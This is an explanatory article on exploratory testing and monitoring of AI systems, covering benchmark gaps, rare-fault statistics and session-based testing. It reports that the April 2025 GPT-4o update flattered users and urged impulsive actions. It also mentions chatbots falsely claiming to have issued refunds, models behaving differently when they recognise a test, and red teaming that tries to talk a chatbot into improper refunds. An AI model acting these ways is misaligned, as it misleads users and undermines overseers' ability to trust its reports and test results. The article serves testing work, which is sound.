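# Exploratory testing and post-deployment monitoring of AI outputs for errors, bias and hallucination

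## What are exploratory testing and monitoring, and what faults do they look for?

Exploratory testing and post-deployment monitoring are two ways of finding faults in the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of the systems covered here use a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In exploratory testing, a person works with the system and chooses each new test based on the result of the last one. In monitoring, the operator repeatedly samples and checks the system's outputs once it is in real use. Both are used alongside benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs, with a scoring rule, that evaluators run in the same way on every model.

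Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days and has no other refund policy. Its chatbot usually gives the right answer, but when a customer mentions that the item was a gift, it sometimes says that gifts can be refunded within 60 days. A public benchmark of general knowledge would miss this error because it contains no questions about the shop. The shop could write its own benchmark of 200 questions about deliveries and returns, but the chatbot might still get full marks if none of them mentioned a gift. An exploratory tester might start with the same plain question about returns, get the right answer, and then vary the circumstances by mentioning a lost receipt, a sale item or a gift. A tester who doesn't think of gifts will miss the error. If the chatbot cites a 60-day policy, the tester checks the shop's policy page, finds no such policy, and asks about gift cards and wedding lists to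 see how far the problem spreads.

Monitoring doesn't require anyone to think of gifts, because customers bring them up themselves. But if 20 of the week's 20,000 conversations contain the false policy and the shop checks a random 300, it has only about a one in four chance of seeing any of the 20. At that rate, the shop would take nearly four weeks on average to see its first case, and by then almost 80 customers would have had the wrong answer. The person checking must also know the policy well enough to notice the error.

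### Models, systems and replies that vary

The language model is only one part of what the shop's customers deal with. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from the country's AI safety institute, describes the model as the core engine and the system as the complete product around it. A system may include a search step that fetches documents for the model to draw on (retrieval-augmented generation), filters on inputs and outputs, and tools, such as one that issues refunds. The false gift policy could come from several of these places. The model may have produced it from other shops' policies in its training text, or the search step may have fetched an old page. Replacing the model would not fix the old page, and testing the model alone would not reveal it. The institute therefore advises evaluators to reach a system the way its users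 do, with the same tools, filters and memory in place.

The gift reply appears only some of the time, which is normal. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2022), the joint testing standard of three standards bodies, defines a non-deterministic system as one that will not always produce the same outputs from the same inputs and starting state. Most chatbots become non-deterministic when they choose words. The model computes a probability for every candidate for the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word), and the software then draws one at random, favouring the likelier ones. If the model has just written "You can return gifts within" and gives "30" a probability of 0.95 and "60" a probability of 0.05, about one such reply in 20 will contain the wrong number, and the rest of the sentence will follow from it. Operators can turn the randomness down,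 but that does not make the system predictable, because a small change in the customer's wording shifts the probabilities.

One passing test therefore proves little. A tester who asks the gift question once has a 95 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, the tester must ask the question 59 times in separate conversations, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. The *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), says that some rate of error is expected from an AI system and that the conditions for accepting it are often thresholds, such as 95 per cent accuracy for an image-recognition system. A system passes if its failure rate, the share of outputs with a given fault, is low enough for its purpose.

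### Hallucination, bias and other errors

To judge whether an output is wrong, a tester needs something to compare it with, called an oracle. This can be a document, a rule, a calculation or an expert's knowledge. In the shop's case, it is the policy page. ISTQB counts the difficulty of defining oracles among the main problems in testing systems that learn from data. The faults below are treated separately mainly for a practical reason: they need quite different oracles.

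A hallucination is a statement that a system presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. Researchers often call truth about the world factuality and support in the source faithfulness. A hallucination often lacks both, but it can lack just one. If the search step fetches last year's policy page, which did allow 60 days for gifts, a chatbot that repeats the page is faithful to its source but wrong about the current policy. A summary of a letter from a customer in Lyon might mention that the customer lives in France, which may well be true but is unfaithful if the letter doesn't mention it. That addition is harmless, but one in a summary of a patient's notes might not be, since a doctor would assume that the notes contained it. Checking faithfulness takes only the source and a careful reader, while checking factuality can take research.

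Bias is a systematic and unjustified difference in outputs between groups of people, or a systematic slant on contested questions. Suppose the shop lets its chatbot offer a voucher after a late delivery, and customers whose names suggest one ethnic background get the offer less often than others with the same complaint. Each reply looks acceptable on its own, so the fault shows only when someone compares many conversations that differ only in the name. A difference is not bias if it is justified, as when customers in two countries get different answers about refunds because the law differs.

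Slant is harder to identify. A chatbot might give fuller and better arguments for one side of the rent control debate, however the user phrases the question, and every sentence might be true. The tester has no policy page to check the answers against, and people who disagree about rent control may also disagree about what a balanced answer is, so any measurement of slant depends partly on who judges it.

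Many wrong outputs are not usefully classed as hallucination or bias. A chatbot may start from correct figures and reason badly, for example by taking a 15 per cent fee off an £80 coat and arriving at a refund of £65 instead of £68. It may ignore an instruction, such as by handling a complaint about an injury that the shop had told it to pass to a person. It may also report work that it has not done. Singapore AISI lists false claims of action among the failures of more autonomous systems, along with processing the wrong refund and exceeding permitted limits. If a chatbot replies "I have issued your refund" when no money has moved, the reply could be classed as hallucination because it is a false statement of fact, but a tester needs the log of what the system did, rather than a reference work, to detect the error.

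### Where exploratory testing comes from

Cem Kaner, an American software tester who later trained as a lawyer and became a professor, coined the phrase "exploratory testing" in 1983 or 1984. Michael Bolton, another tester, gives the year as 1983 in *Where Do You Want To Go Today?* (DevelopSense, 2015), a talk he calls largely a personal memoir. That year also fits Kaner's keynote *The Nature of Exploratory Testing* (2006), which took stock of the subject "after 23 years". The phrase first appeared in print in 1988, in Kaner's book *Testing Computer Software*. *History of Definitions of ET* (Bach, 2015) quotes the book's loose explanations of it, including "whatever comes to mind" and "guerrilla raids". The main account of the practice's history comes from Kaner, James Bach and Bolton, who all promoted it, so the account is favorable.

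Kaner (2006), in *Updating some core concepts in software testing*, recalled that the phrase "exploratory testing" described "a survival skill". Testers in Silicon Valley had to do good work without a complete and trustworthy specification of what the program should do. According to Satisfice's *Exploratory Testing*, an essay by Bach, the name was modeled on "exploratory data analysis", the statistician John Tukey's term. Testers of AI systems are in much the same position as those early testers, and arguably a worse one. As ISTQB points out, the requirements for such systems often begin as vague goals, and the rest come from the training data without being written down.

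Kaner contrasted exploratory testing with scripted testing, in which testers work from cases written in advance. ISO/IEC/IEEE define a test case as a set of preconditions, inputs and expected results. A benchmark is almost entirely scripted, since even the comparison with the expected answer follows a fixed rule. Kaner objected that a script determines what the tester does and looks for, and therefore also "the bugs the tester should miss". The script's author also has to make these choices early, before anyone understands the product well.

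Kaner's example is a 1980s office telephone system made by Telenova. A stockbroker trying out the phones reported that they crashed at random, often at busy times. The testers were baffled because every function worked and they had exercised every line and branch of the code. The cause was in the list of calls on hold. A user could hold at most ten calls and the programmers had left room for 20, but an undiscovered error could let extra records accumulate, and the twenty-first crashed the phone. Testers who didn't know about that error could not get past ten in the laboratory. Telenova then built a simulator that imitated long random chains of events on 100 phones. After each run, programmers and testers tried to reproduce the failures and fixed what they could. Once the logs showed almost no failures, they moved on to the next group of features. Kaner counts this as a classic case of exploratory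 testing, even though a machine generated the inputs, because people used each result to decide where to look next.

Kaner defines exploratory testing as an approach in which testers learn about the product, design tests, run them and interpret the results in parallel, with each activity supporting the others. Under this definition, published after two meetings in 2006, individual testers also have the freedom and responsibility to keep making their work more valuable. Kaner at first treated exploration as a technique. At a workshop in 1999, after several talks on the subject, a participant named Gelperin concluded that the speakers had all described normal testing, and asked what made exploratory testing different. Kaner came to think this was a fair point, and could find no technique that testers couldn't use in an exploratory way, including stress testing and testing from a specification.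 Since then Kaner has called exploration an approach, which testers can follow to a greater or lesser degree.

Testers have never fully agreed on what exploratory testing is. In 2001 Bach called testing exploratory to the extent that testers control the design of their tests as they go and use what they learn to design better ones. Kaner wanted to add that nobody should require them to produce materials for others to reuse or for managers to review. Someone testing an AI system who must save every prompt and reply so that a colleague can rerun them is exploring by Bach's definition but not by Kaner's. By 2015 Bach and Bolton had dropped the term from their own teaching because they considered all testing exploratory to some degree. ISO/IEC/IEEE kept it, and describe a tester who "spontaneously designs and executes tests" from existing knowledge, earlier results and rules of thumb. Bach's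 essay for Satisfice disputes the emphasis on spontaneity, since a tester who stops to think hard about what to try next is exploring just as much.

People often confuse exploratory testing with ad hoc testing. ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* defines ad hoc testing as having no formal preparation, recognised design technique or expectations about results. An example is typing whatever comes to mind into the shop's chatbot for an afternoon. An exploratory tester has a purpose and some theory of how the product might fail, and often works in timed sessions, each with a charter that briefly states what to investigate. Bolton's talk for DevelopSense attributes the difference to skill. Bach tried to rescue the phrase "ad hoc" in the 1990s, then gave up and adopted Kaner's term, "exploratory testing".

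Red teaming differs from exploratory testing in what it looks for. A red team acts as an attacker or a user with bad intentions and tries, for example, to talk the chatbot into refunding a coat that nobody bought. ISTQB lists it next to exploratory testing as a separate technique for language models, and TestCollab's *CT-AI v2.0*, a software vendor's summary of the syllabus, defines it as a "systematic fault attack". The methods overlap considerably, since a red teamer also learns from each reply and adjusts the next attempt. But an honest customer with an unwanted kettle can get the false gift policy from the shop's chatbot without attacking it.

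### From testing to monitoring

Kaner also argued against repeating the same tests by distinguishing manufacturing faults from design faults, and this distinction helps to explain why AI systems need monitoring as well. Badly wired brakes are a fault in one car, so it makes sense to inspect every car in the same way. A design fault is in every copy of a product, so a tester learns nothing by looking for the same one repeatedly. Kaner treated software faults as design faults, but a chatbot can have both kinds. Its tendency to invent gift policies is a design fault, which exploration can uncover. Its individual replies can also be good or bad, as individual cars can, so somebody has to inspect them. The comparison with a factory is limited because a factory makes the same car all year, while customers keep asking a chatbot new things.

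*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring broadly as any measurement of a system after it has gone into at least partial operation. Finding faults in outputs requires repeated measurement, because a change cannot be seen in a single count. Monitoring grew out of running ordinary software. By 2008, developers were settling on an approach called DevOps, which built automated testing and monitoring into the whole cycle of development and release. Engineers later extended it to machine learning under the name MLOps.

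Those older tools are not enough for a chatbot. A conventional monitor raises an alarm when a server stops responding, slows down or returns an error code. The false gift policy arrives promptly, in good English and without an error code, so it triggers no alarm. To catch it, a person or a program has to compare the reply with the actual policy. The program is often a judge model, a language model that grades another model's outputs.

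A monitor that randomly samples production traffic (the real requests users send and the replies they get) can also estimate how often a fault occurs. Exploratory testing cannot provide that estimate, because the tester chooses prompts to provoke faults. If three of a tester's 40 prompts produce a false policy, the shop still does not know how many customers get one. However, a tester can ask a follow-up question on the spot, while a monitor has only what customers asked.

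## Why do good benchmark scores not rule out serious failures in use?

A benchmark score is usually an average, the share of items that a model handled correctly. A model can score high and still have a serious fault for several unrelated reasons. The benchmark may contain nothing that provokes the fault, or its items may be unlike what users send. It may be too small to catch a fault that occurs once in thousands of replies. The average may also hide that the model gets the same task right on one try and wrong on the next. These problems have different remedies. For instance, adding more items of the same kind helps catch rare faults, but it won't reveal faults on a topic that nobody thought to include.

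### Items that miss the fault or the user

The shop's 200 questions about deliveries and returns missed the false gift policy because nobody had written a question about gifts. Published benchmarks can have similar gaps, because their builders often start from whatever material is at hand. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences and found that 27 per cent relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking items from datasets that are easy to get. One example is reusing a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good mark does not predict how a model copes with awkward numbers. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only about half of the articles offered any evidence that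 the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

A benchmark may cover the right topic but test different kinds of requests from those users make. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with real conversations between people and language models. The benchmarks mostly test science and fact lookup, whereas the users wanted knowledge they could apply and structured explanations.

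Problem statements in two standard programming benchmarks were more detailed than developers' real requests to coding agents (AI systems that edit a program's code on their own). *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real requests with 1,229 statements from the benchmarks. In 88 per cent of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and little else, for example that the program crashes on empty input and needs fixing. Only 7 per cent of the benchmark statements were that bare. Most of the other benchmark statements added details such as steps to reproduce the fault or the behaviour the user wanted instead.

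The team then rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks in the way real users write, leaving the code and the correct fix unchanged, and ran seven models on both versions. The share of tasks solved fell by 6.4 percentage points on average. One model also rose from fourth place to second, although it had started only a point behind second place. The fall came from missing information, as casual wording made little difference. In bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour made a difference of about 8 points. Part of the fall therefore reflects a harder task, since a one-line request may not settle what the right fix is, but users still get worse results.

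Evaluators also usually test a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, while most people use a chatbot that adds hidden instructions and filters. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts by both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times each. Across nine benchmarks, including tests of social bias and flattery, accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API, and the answers were slightly more consistent. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as that between GPT 5.3 and the newer GPT 5.4. The researchers tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API by adding hidden instructions leaked from the products and by changing the settings, but neither reliably closed the gap. The cause remains uncertain because they could not confirm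 that both routes led to exactly the same model, which the developers do not disclose. Even so, a buyer who relies on an API score may get a less accurate chatbot. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which is called evaluation awareness.

### Faults too rare for the test

The calculation that gave 59 repeats of the gift question works for any fault. If a share p of a system's outputs have the fault, the chance that n randomly drawn outputs are all free of it is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, if 1 in 1,000 outputs has the fault, a tester who checks 300 will miss it about 74 per cent of the time, since 0.999^300 is about 0.74. The table gives the chance of missing the fault in other cases.

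| True failure rate | 300 tests | 3,000 tests | 30,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% | 5% |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. By convention, statisticians use the failure rate at which the test would have had only a 5 per cent chance of finding none. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. For the shop, 300 replies without a false policy give an upper bound of 1 per cent, which still allows up to 200 bad replies a week in 20,000 conversations.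 Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 tests without a failure.

The mismatch is far greater for a large developer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day. A fault that affects one reply in a million has a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing in 5,000 tests, but would occur about 1,000 times in a billion replies. Their version of the formula multiplies together a separate probability for each query, because some prompts are much more likely than others to cause a fault.

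All of this assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same population as the real requests. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than 300 separate questions. And 300 error-free answers about late deliveries set no upper limit on the error rate for questions about gifts.

A test that finds no failures is still evidence of a low failure rate, but its strength depends on the rates being compared. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a result should move someone undecided between two rates, one half the other. The example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If none of the replies is harmful, the result favours a harmful-reply rate of 0.5 per cent over 1 per cent by about 14 to 1. The same result is very weak evidence for 0.05 per cent over 0.1 per cent,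 favouring the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1.

In the first of these cases, even a single harmful reply would favour the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1, because about five would be expected at the higher rate. But if the tester can reproduce that reply, it would also show that the model can produce harmful replies, a possibility that a test with no harmful replies can neither confirm nor rule out. Kaur audited eight sets of safety tests and concludes that they are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

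### What an average hides

An average score gives every error the same weight, however harmful it is. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology, after a radiologist had marked which wrong options could harm a patient. The models averaged 73.5 per cent without reference material, 76.0 per cent with a simple search of a radiology website, and 78.1 per cent with a multi-step search. The researchers also measured what they call dangerous overconfidence, meaning harmful wrong answers that a model gives consistently when asked repeatedly. It fell from 8.0 to 5.7 per cent with the simple search but was 8.0 per cent again with the multi-step search. A hospital that chose on accuracy alone would pick the multi-step search and get more of these errors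 than with the simple one. Harmful errors were also concentrated in certain questions. On each of the 15 worst, more than half of the models chose a harmful option when they had no reference material.

A model that always fails the same 3 per cent of tasks also has the same average score as one that fails every task 3 per cent of the time. Users can learn which jobs not to give the first model, but they have to check everything the second one produces. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) built a benchmark to tell the two apart. The tasks are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a task only if at least one of a panel of models had failed it and at least three out of four people had solved it. Each of the 136 tasks that passed their checks comes in four versions,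 which follow the same logic but differ in such things as names, word order or layout. The researchers ran each of the resulting 544 prompts six times on 18 models, without tools.

The five best models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on the ordinary measure, which is the share of single tries that were right. The stricter measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 tries right when it tries each of the four versions four times. The researchers estimate this chance from the six runs of each prompt. A prompt scores 1 if the model answered it correctly every time. If one run was wrong, the prompt scores a third, because only five of the 15 possible ways to pick four runs avoid the wrong one. The task's score is the four prompts' scores multiplied together.

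By this measure the five best models averaged 86 per cent, ranging from 80.5 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences on single tries became large when all 16 tries had to be right. The gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra grew from 6.6 points to 29.4, though about four of those points came from Opus's refusals to answer.

Some fall is inevitable when all 16 tries must succeed. If each try had an independent 97 per cent chance of success, all 16 would succeed only 61 per cent of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated in particular prompts. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from prompts that it got right only sometimes. Among the 12 best models, most tasks with any failures had them in only one of the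 four versions. In one task about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version and had little trouble with the other three. An evaluator who had written only one of those three would have found almost no errors.

The 86 per cent figure is not a guide to reliability in everyday work. Kelly and colleagues chose the tasks because models had failed them, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which the shop's chatbot may never have to do. The comparison with people is also incomplete. People got 90.8 per cent of the original versions right on one try, without a calculator or other aids, but nobody asked them to repeat the tasks or attempt the variants.

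### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model as endorsing harmful ideas.

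Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran benchmarks of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, which it calls offline evaluations. The results were generally good, including on tests of behaviour. Its safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were studying related matters such as emotional reliance.

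OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Finally, in-house experts spent time talking with the model, a step the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about a change in its tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

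The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it whether or not its advice was good.

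The update had good scores and users liked it, and only the testers' impressions counted against it. OpenAI decided to launch, and has since said that "this was the wrong call". The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

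OpenAI then promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or based on testers' judgement and the A/B test looks good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would improve its benchmarks and A/B tests, check more thoroughly that models follow its published Model Spec, and announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

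### How much weight should testers' impressions carry?

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule testers' informal "vibe checks". This is a natural reading and close to OpenAI's own, but the case came to light because the launch went wrong, which makes the testers' judgement look better in hindsight. The update was one of five major ones to GPT-4o in about a year, and OpenAI does not say whether testers had also felt uneasy about the others. Nobody has published figures on how often such impressions are false alarms.

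The missing figure greatly affects how often the warnings are right. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 200 updates are seriously faulty, and that testers feel uneasy about nine of those ten. If they also feel uneasy about 30 per cent of the 190 sound updates, that adds 57 false alarms, and only about one warning in seven is right. If they feel uneasy about only 2 per cent of the sound updates, about 70 per cent of the warnings are right. In the first case, blocking every launch that made testers uneasy would mostly delay sound updates. Yet even a one-in-seven chance of a serious fault is reason enough to spend a few days investigating before hundreds of millions of people get the update.

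The team can use those days to turn the impression into a measurement. A tester who says that a model feels off can often point to the conversations behind that impression. The team looks for what they have in common, defines the fault clearly enough for someone else to identify it, and collects perhaps 300 prompts that might provoke it, such as messages from users who plan to quit their job on a whim. It runs the old and new versions on all of them. Graders who do not know which version wrote which reply then count the replies that show the fault. If the old version endorses the plan in 30 of 300 replies and the new one in 60, the rise is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 16. The team should decide before seeing the results how large a rise would stop the launch, because people who are eager to release a model can explain away almost any number.

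One test for sycophancy, which Wang and colleagues included in their comparison, does not require knowing who is right. Each item pairs a person's account of a conflict with a version that reverses the moral position. A model that sides with the writer in both versions is telling at least one of them what they want to hear.

A measurement of this kind covers only the fault that the team has named. OpenAI's testers talked about tone and style, and a study of tone might have led to fewer exclamation marks but left the bad advice in place. If the comparison finds no problem and the testers are still uneasy, somebody has to judge without numbers. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals makes room for such judgements, but also for an unknown number of false alarms.

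The 300 prompts are themselves a small benchmark and have a benchmark's advantages. The team can rerun them on the next update and compare the results, whereas two rounds of vibe checks may differ because the testers differ. The team can also put the same questions to different developers' models, as Kelly and colleagues did in ranking 18 models. Automatic scoring also saves time. A judge model graded the 58,752 replies behind that ranking, which would take a person reading one reply a minute about six months of full-time work.

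Keeping the questions fixed makes scores comparable over time, but any gaps in the questions remain. As a compromise, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) proposes that evaluators aim to keep 65 per cent of a test set the same from one round to the next and change the rest. The prompts come from real users, from experts who probe situations that users seldom raise, and from software that fills the remaining gaps. Evaluators keep the prompts private so that vendors cannot tune their models to them. This way, the shop could add questions about gifts in the next round and still compare most of its results with the last one.

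## How is an exploratory test of an AI system carried out?

The brothers Jonathan and James Bach devised session-based test management, which organises exploratory testing into timed sessions with charters, while leading a team that tested a large product for a demanding client. Jonathan Bach (2000) explains in *Session-Based Test Management* that the testers changed their plans constantly and wrote little down, so it was hard to know at the end of a day what they had covered.

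### Charters, sessions and debriefings

A session is an uninterrupted stretch of about 90 minutes devoted to one charter. In Bach's sample session, the tester's charter was to analyse the View menu of a mapping program and report areas of risk. The tester found that the program sometimes prompted for a CD that was already in the drive, and that it left out street names when the user zoomed in quickly. The tester also asked how anyone can know which details should appear at each zoom level, the kind of question that people who test AI systems face all the time.

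The tester keeps a session sheet with notes, faults, open questions and a rough breakdown of the time spent on testing, investigating faults and setting up. If something important turns up outside the charter, the tester may follow it and record how much of the session it took. Afterwards the tester and the test manager hold a short debriefing about what happened, what the session achieved, what got in the way, what remains to be done and how the tester feels about it. The manager then writes new charters for anything that needs follow-up. Because sessions are similar in length, the manager can also estimate how many will fit before a release.

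The Bachs expected each tester to complete about three sessions a day, but over two months the average was nearer two because other work took up so much time. When they tried skipping debriefings, the session sheets became poor and the figures drawn from them were meaningless. Bach concedes that the method is a heavy burden on the test manager and that good testing does not strictly need this much structure.

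For an AI system, the sheet should also include the exact prompts, the full replies, and the versions of the model and any documents it uses. Without these, a colleague may be unable to reproduce a fault. *Testing the Untestable* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) quotes a student who reported that faults in a model's responses were hard for another person to re-create.

TMAP's *Test Design for Intelligent Machines*, a guide from a long-established testing method, recommends charters over detailed test cases for generative AI because the outputs are uncertain. A test case can allow for some of that uncertainty by accepting any reply that meets a rule. Kaner's objection to scripts is a stronger reason to use charters, because whoever writes a script must choose the questions before knowing which ones cause trouble. Neither reason establishes whether exploration finds more faults.

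### An invented session on a document assistant

This example session is invented. A company has an assistant that answers employees' questions about travel and expenses, using passages that a search step picks from the company's documents. The tester has the documents open and can see which passages the search step picked. Each prompt starts a new conversation, so that earlier replies don't affect later ones. The charter is "Find out how the assistant answers travel questions when the documents don't cover the question or the user is mistaken. Report any answer that the documents do not support."

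The tester begins with a question that the travel policy answers plainly: "What is the most I can spend on a hotel in Manchester?" The assistant answers £140 a night, which matches the policy's table of limits. Evidently the search step can find the table and the model can read it, so the tester picks a city that the table doesn't cover.

The assistant answers the question "What is the hotel limit in Oslo?" with £165 a night, citing the travel policy. The policy's table has no entry for Norway, and £165 is the limit for Germany. The table is followed by an instruction to ask the finance team about countries not listed, but the search step retrieved the table without it. The software that prepared the documents for searching had split them into short pieces, and one split fell just below the table. The model might have ignored the instruction even if it had received it.

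The tester therefore asks, "What should I do if a country has no hotel limit?" This time the passages include the line, and the assistant correctly refers the employee to the finance team. The missing line now looks like the cause of the Oslo error. If so, other tables with notes under them should cause similar errors, so the tester looks for one.

The mileage table allows 45p a mile, and a note beneath it requires a manager's approval before any drive of more than 200 miles. The tester writes, "I'm driving 260 miles for work in my own car. What can I claim?" The assistant correctly answers £117 but doesn't mention approval. The note is missing from the passages again. An employee who relied on this answer might have to pay for the trip.

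Next the tester checks whether supplying the note is enough when the employee has the rule wrong, by asking, "The approval rule for long drives was dropped last year, so can I just claim for 260 miles?" The search step picks the note, probably because the question mentions approval, yet the assistant replies that the employee can claim £117 straight away. The model had the note, so the search step did not cause this error.

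The tester removes the false claim to see whether it caused the error, changing as little else as possible: "Is there an approval rule for long drives, or can I just claim for 260 miles?" The search step picks the same note, and the assistant correctly answers that the employee needs approval first. The false claim is now the likely cause, but the difference could be due to chance because each version has had only one reply. The tester marks both prompts for rerunning and spends the rest of the session on other tables.

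In the debriefing, the tester reports the missing notes and the error after the false claim as separate faults. The manager asks the developers to keep each table with its notes, and writes a charter for the company's other documents with such tables. The tester can't decide whether a mileage answer that omits the approval rule is wrong or just brief, so the manager asks the finance team.

Many real teams could not have traced the faults this far. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 professionals who build products on language models, and 17 had trouble using their evaluation results to make improvements. Often they couldn't tell whether a bad result came from the prompt, the search step or the model. One team learned from a user that its chatbot seemed patronising, but couldn't tell from this which part to change. A tester who can see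 the retrieved passages and changes one thing at a time has a better chance of finding the cause.

### What testers try for each kind of fault

Testers build up a stock of prompts that tend to expose particular faults. The examples in the table are for the same invented assistant.

| Fault | What the tester does | Example | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Includes a false premise | "Now that everyone can travel first class, how do I book?" | The reply accepts the premise |
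| Hallucination | Invents a name | "How do I join the Harrow travel scheme?" | The reply describes the scheme |
| Hallucination | Asks something the documents don't answer | "What is the hotel limit in Oslo?" | The reply gives a figure |
| Hallucination | Asks for the source | "Which section sets that limit?" | The section doesn't exist or doesn't contain the limit |
| Bias | Changes one personal detail | "I'm 29 [or 61]. Which training courses can I apply for?" | The advice differs although the rules don't mention age |
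| Other errors | Rewords the question | "Is breakfast covered?" and "Can I claim for breakfast?" | The answers conflict |
| Other errors | Prolongs the conversation | Mentions working three days a week, then asks about holiday 20 questions later | The reply gives the full-time allowance |
| Other errors | Gives contradictory instructions | "Answer in one sentence and explain every exception." | The reply drops exceptions without warning |

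Tests with invented names need controls, because an assistant that refused every question would pass them all. The tester should also ask about schemes that exist. Before testing, the tester must search the documents to make sure that no real scheme has the invented name.

Custer (2025), in *Metaphors for Testing AI*, suggests asking what shortcuts an AI system could take that would look like doing the work. For example, an assistant could appear to answer from the company's documents while relying on what the model learned in training. This is hard to detect when the documents contain common knowledge, but a tester can change a figure in a test copy of a document and see whether the answer changes too. Custer also mentions research from 2023 in which a language model found facts more reliably at the start or end of its material than in the middle. Newer models may do better, but a tester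 can easily check by asking about something halfway through a long manual.

James Bach and Michael Bolton's list of recurring model faults, published on DevelopSense, can also suggest prompts. "Placation", for example, means that the model changes its answer as soon as the user expresses any concern. To test for it, the tester gets a correct answer, replies "Are you sure?" and sees whether the answer changes. "Capriciousness" means inconsistent answers to similar questions. Such lists go out of date; in May 2024, Bach and Bolton removed an entry on the inability to handle pictures because GPT-4o could accept them.

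In tests for bias, changing a name can suggest a different age or social class as well as a different ethnic background, so it is worth trying several names for each group. A single striking result gives the tester something to follow up. Ministry of Testing's *Metamorphic and adversarial strategies for testing AI systems* reports that typing "CEO" into Meta AI produced four pictures, all of men who looked white and wealthy. The article sensibly advises checking other attributes next, such as age and religion. But four pictures from one prompt cannot show how strong the pattern is. Measuring that takes many more outputs and a statistical comparison.

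### How to judge an output without an expected answer

In the invented session, the tester could settle almost every question by checking the documents, but often there is no such reference. If an employee asks the assistant to plan three days of client visits, many plans would be good. The tester can still check a plan against rules that any good one must meet, such as no overlapping meetings and no hotel above the limit, or show it to someone who makes such trips.

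A tester can also compare outputs with one another. Metamorphic testing, which the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the computer scientist T. Y. Chen, checks whether the outputs for related inputs are related in the way they must be. Someone testing a program that calculates sines may not know the sine of 40 degrees but does know that it equals the sine of 140 degrees. If the program gives two different values, at least one must be wrong.

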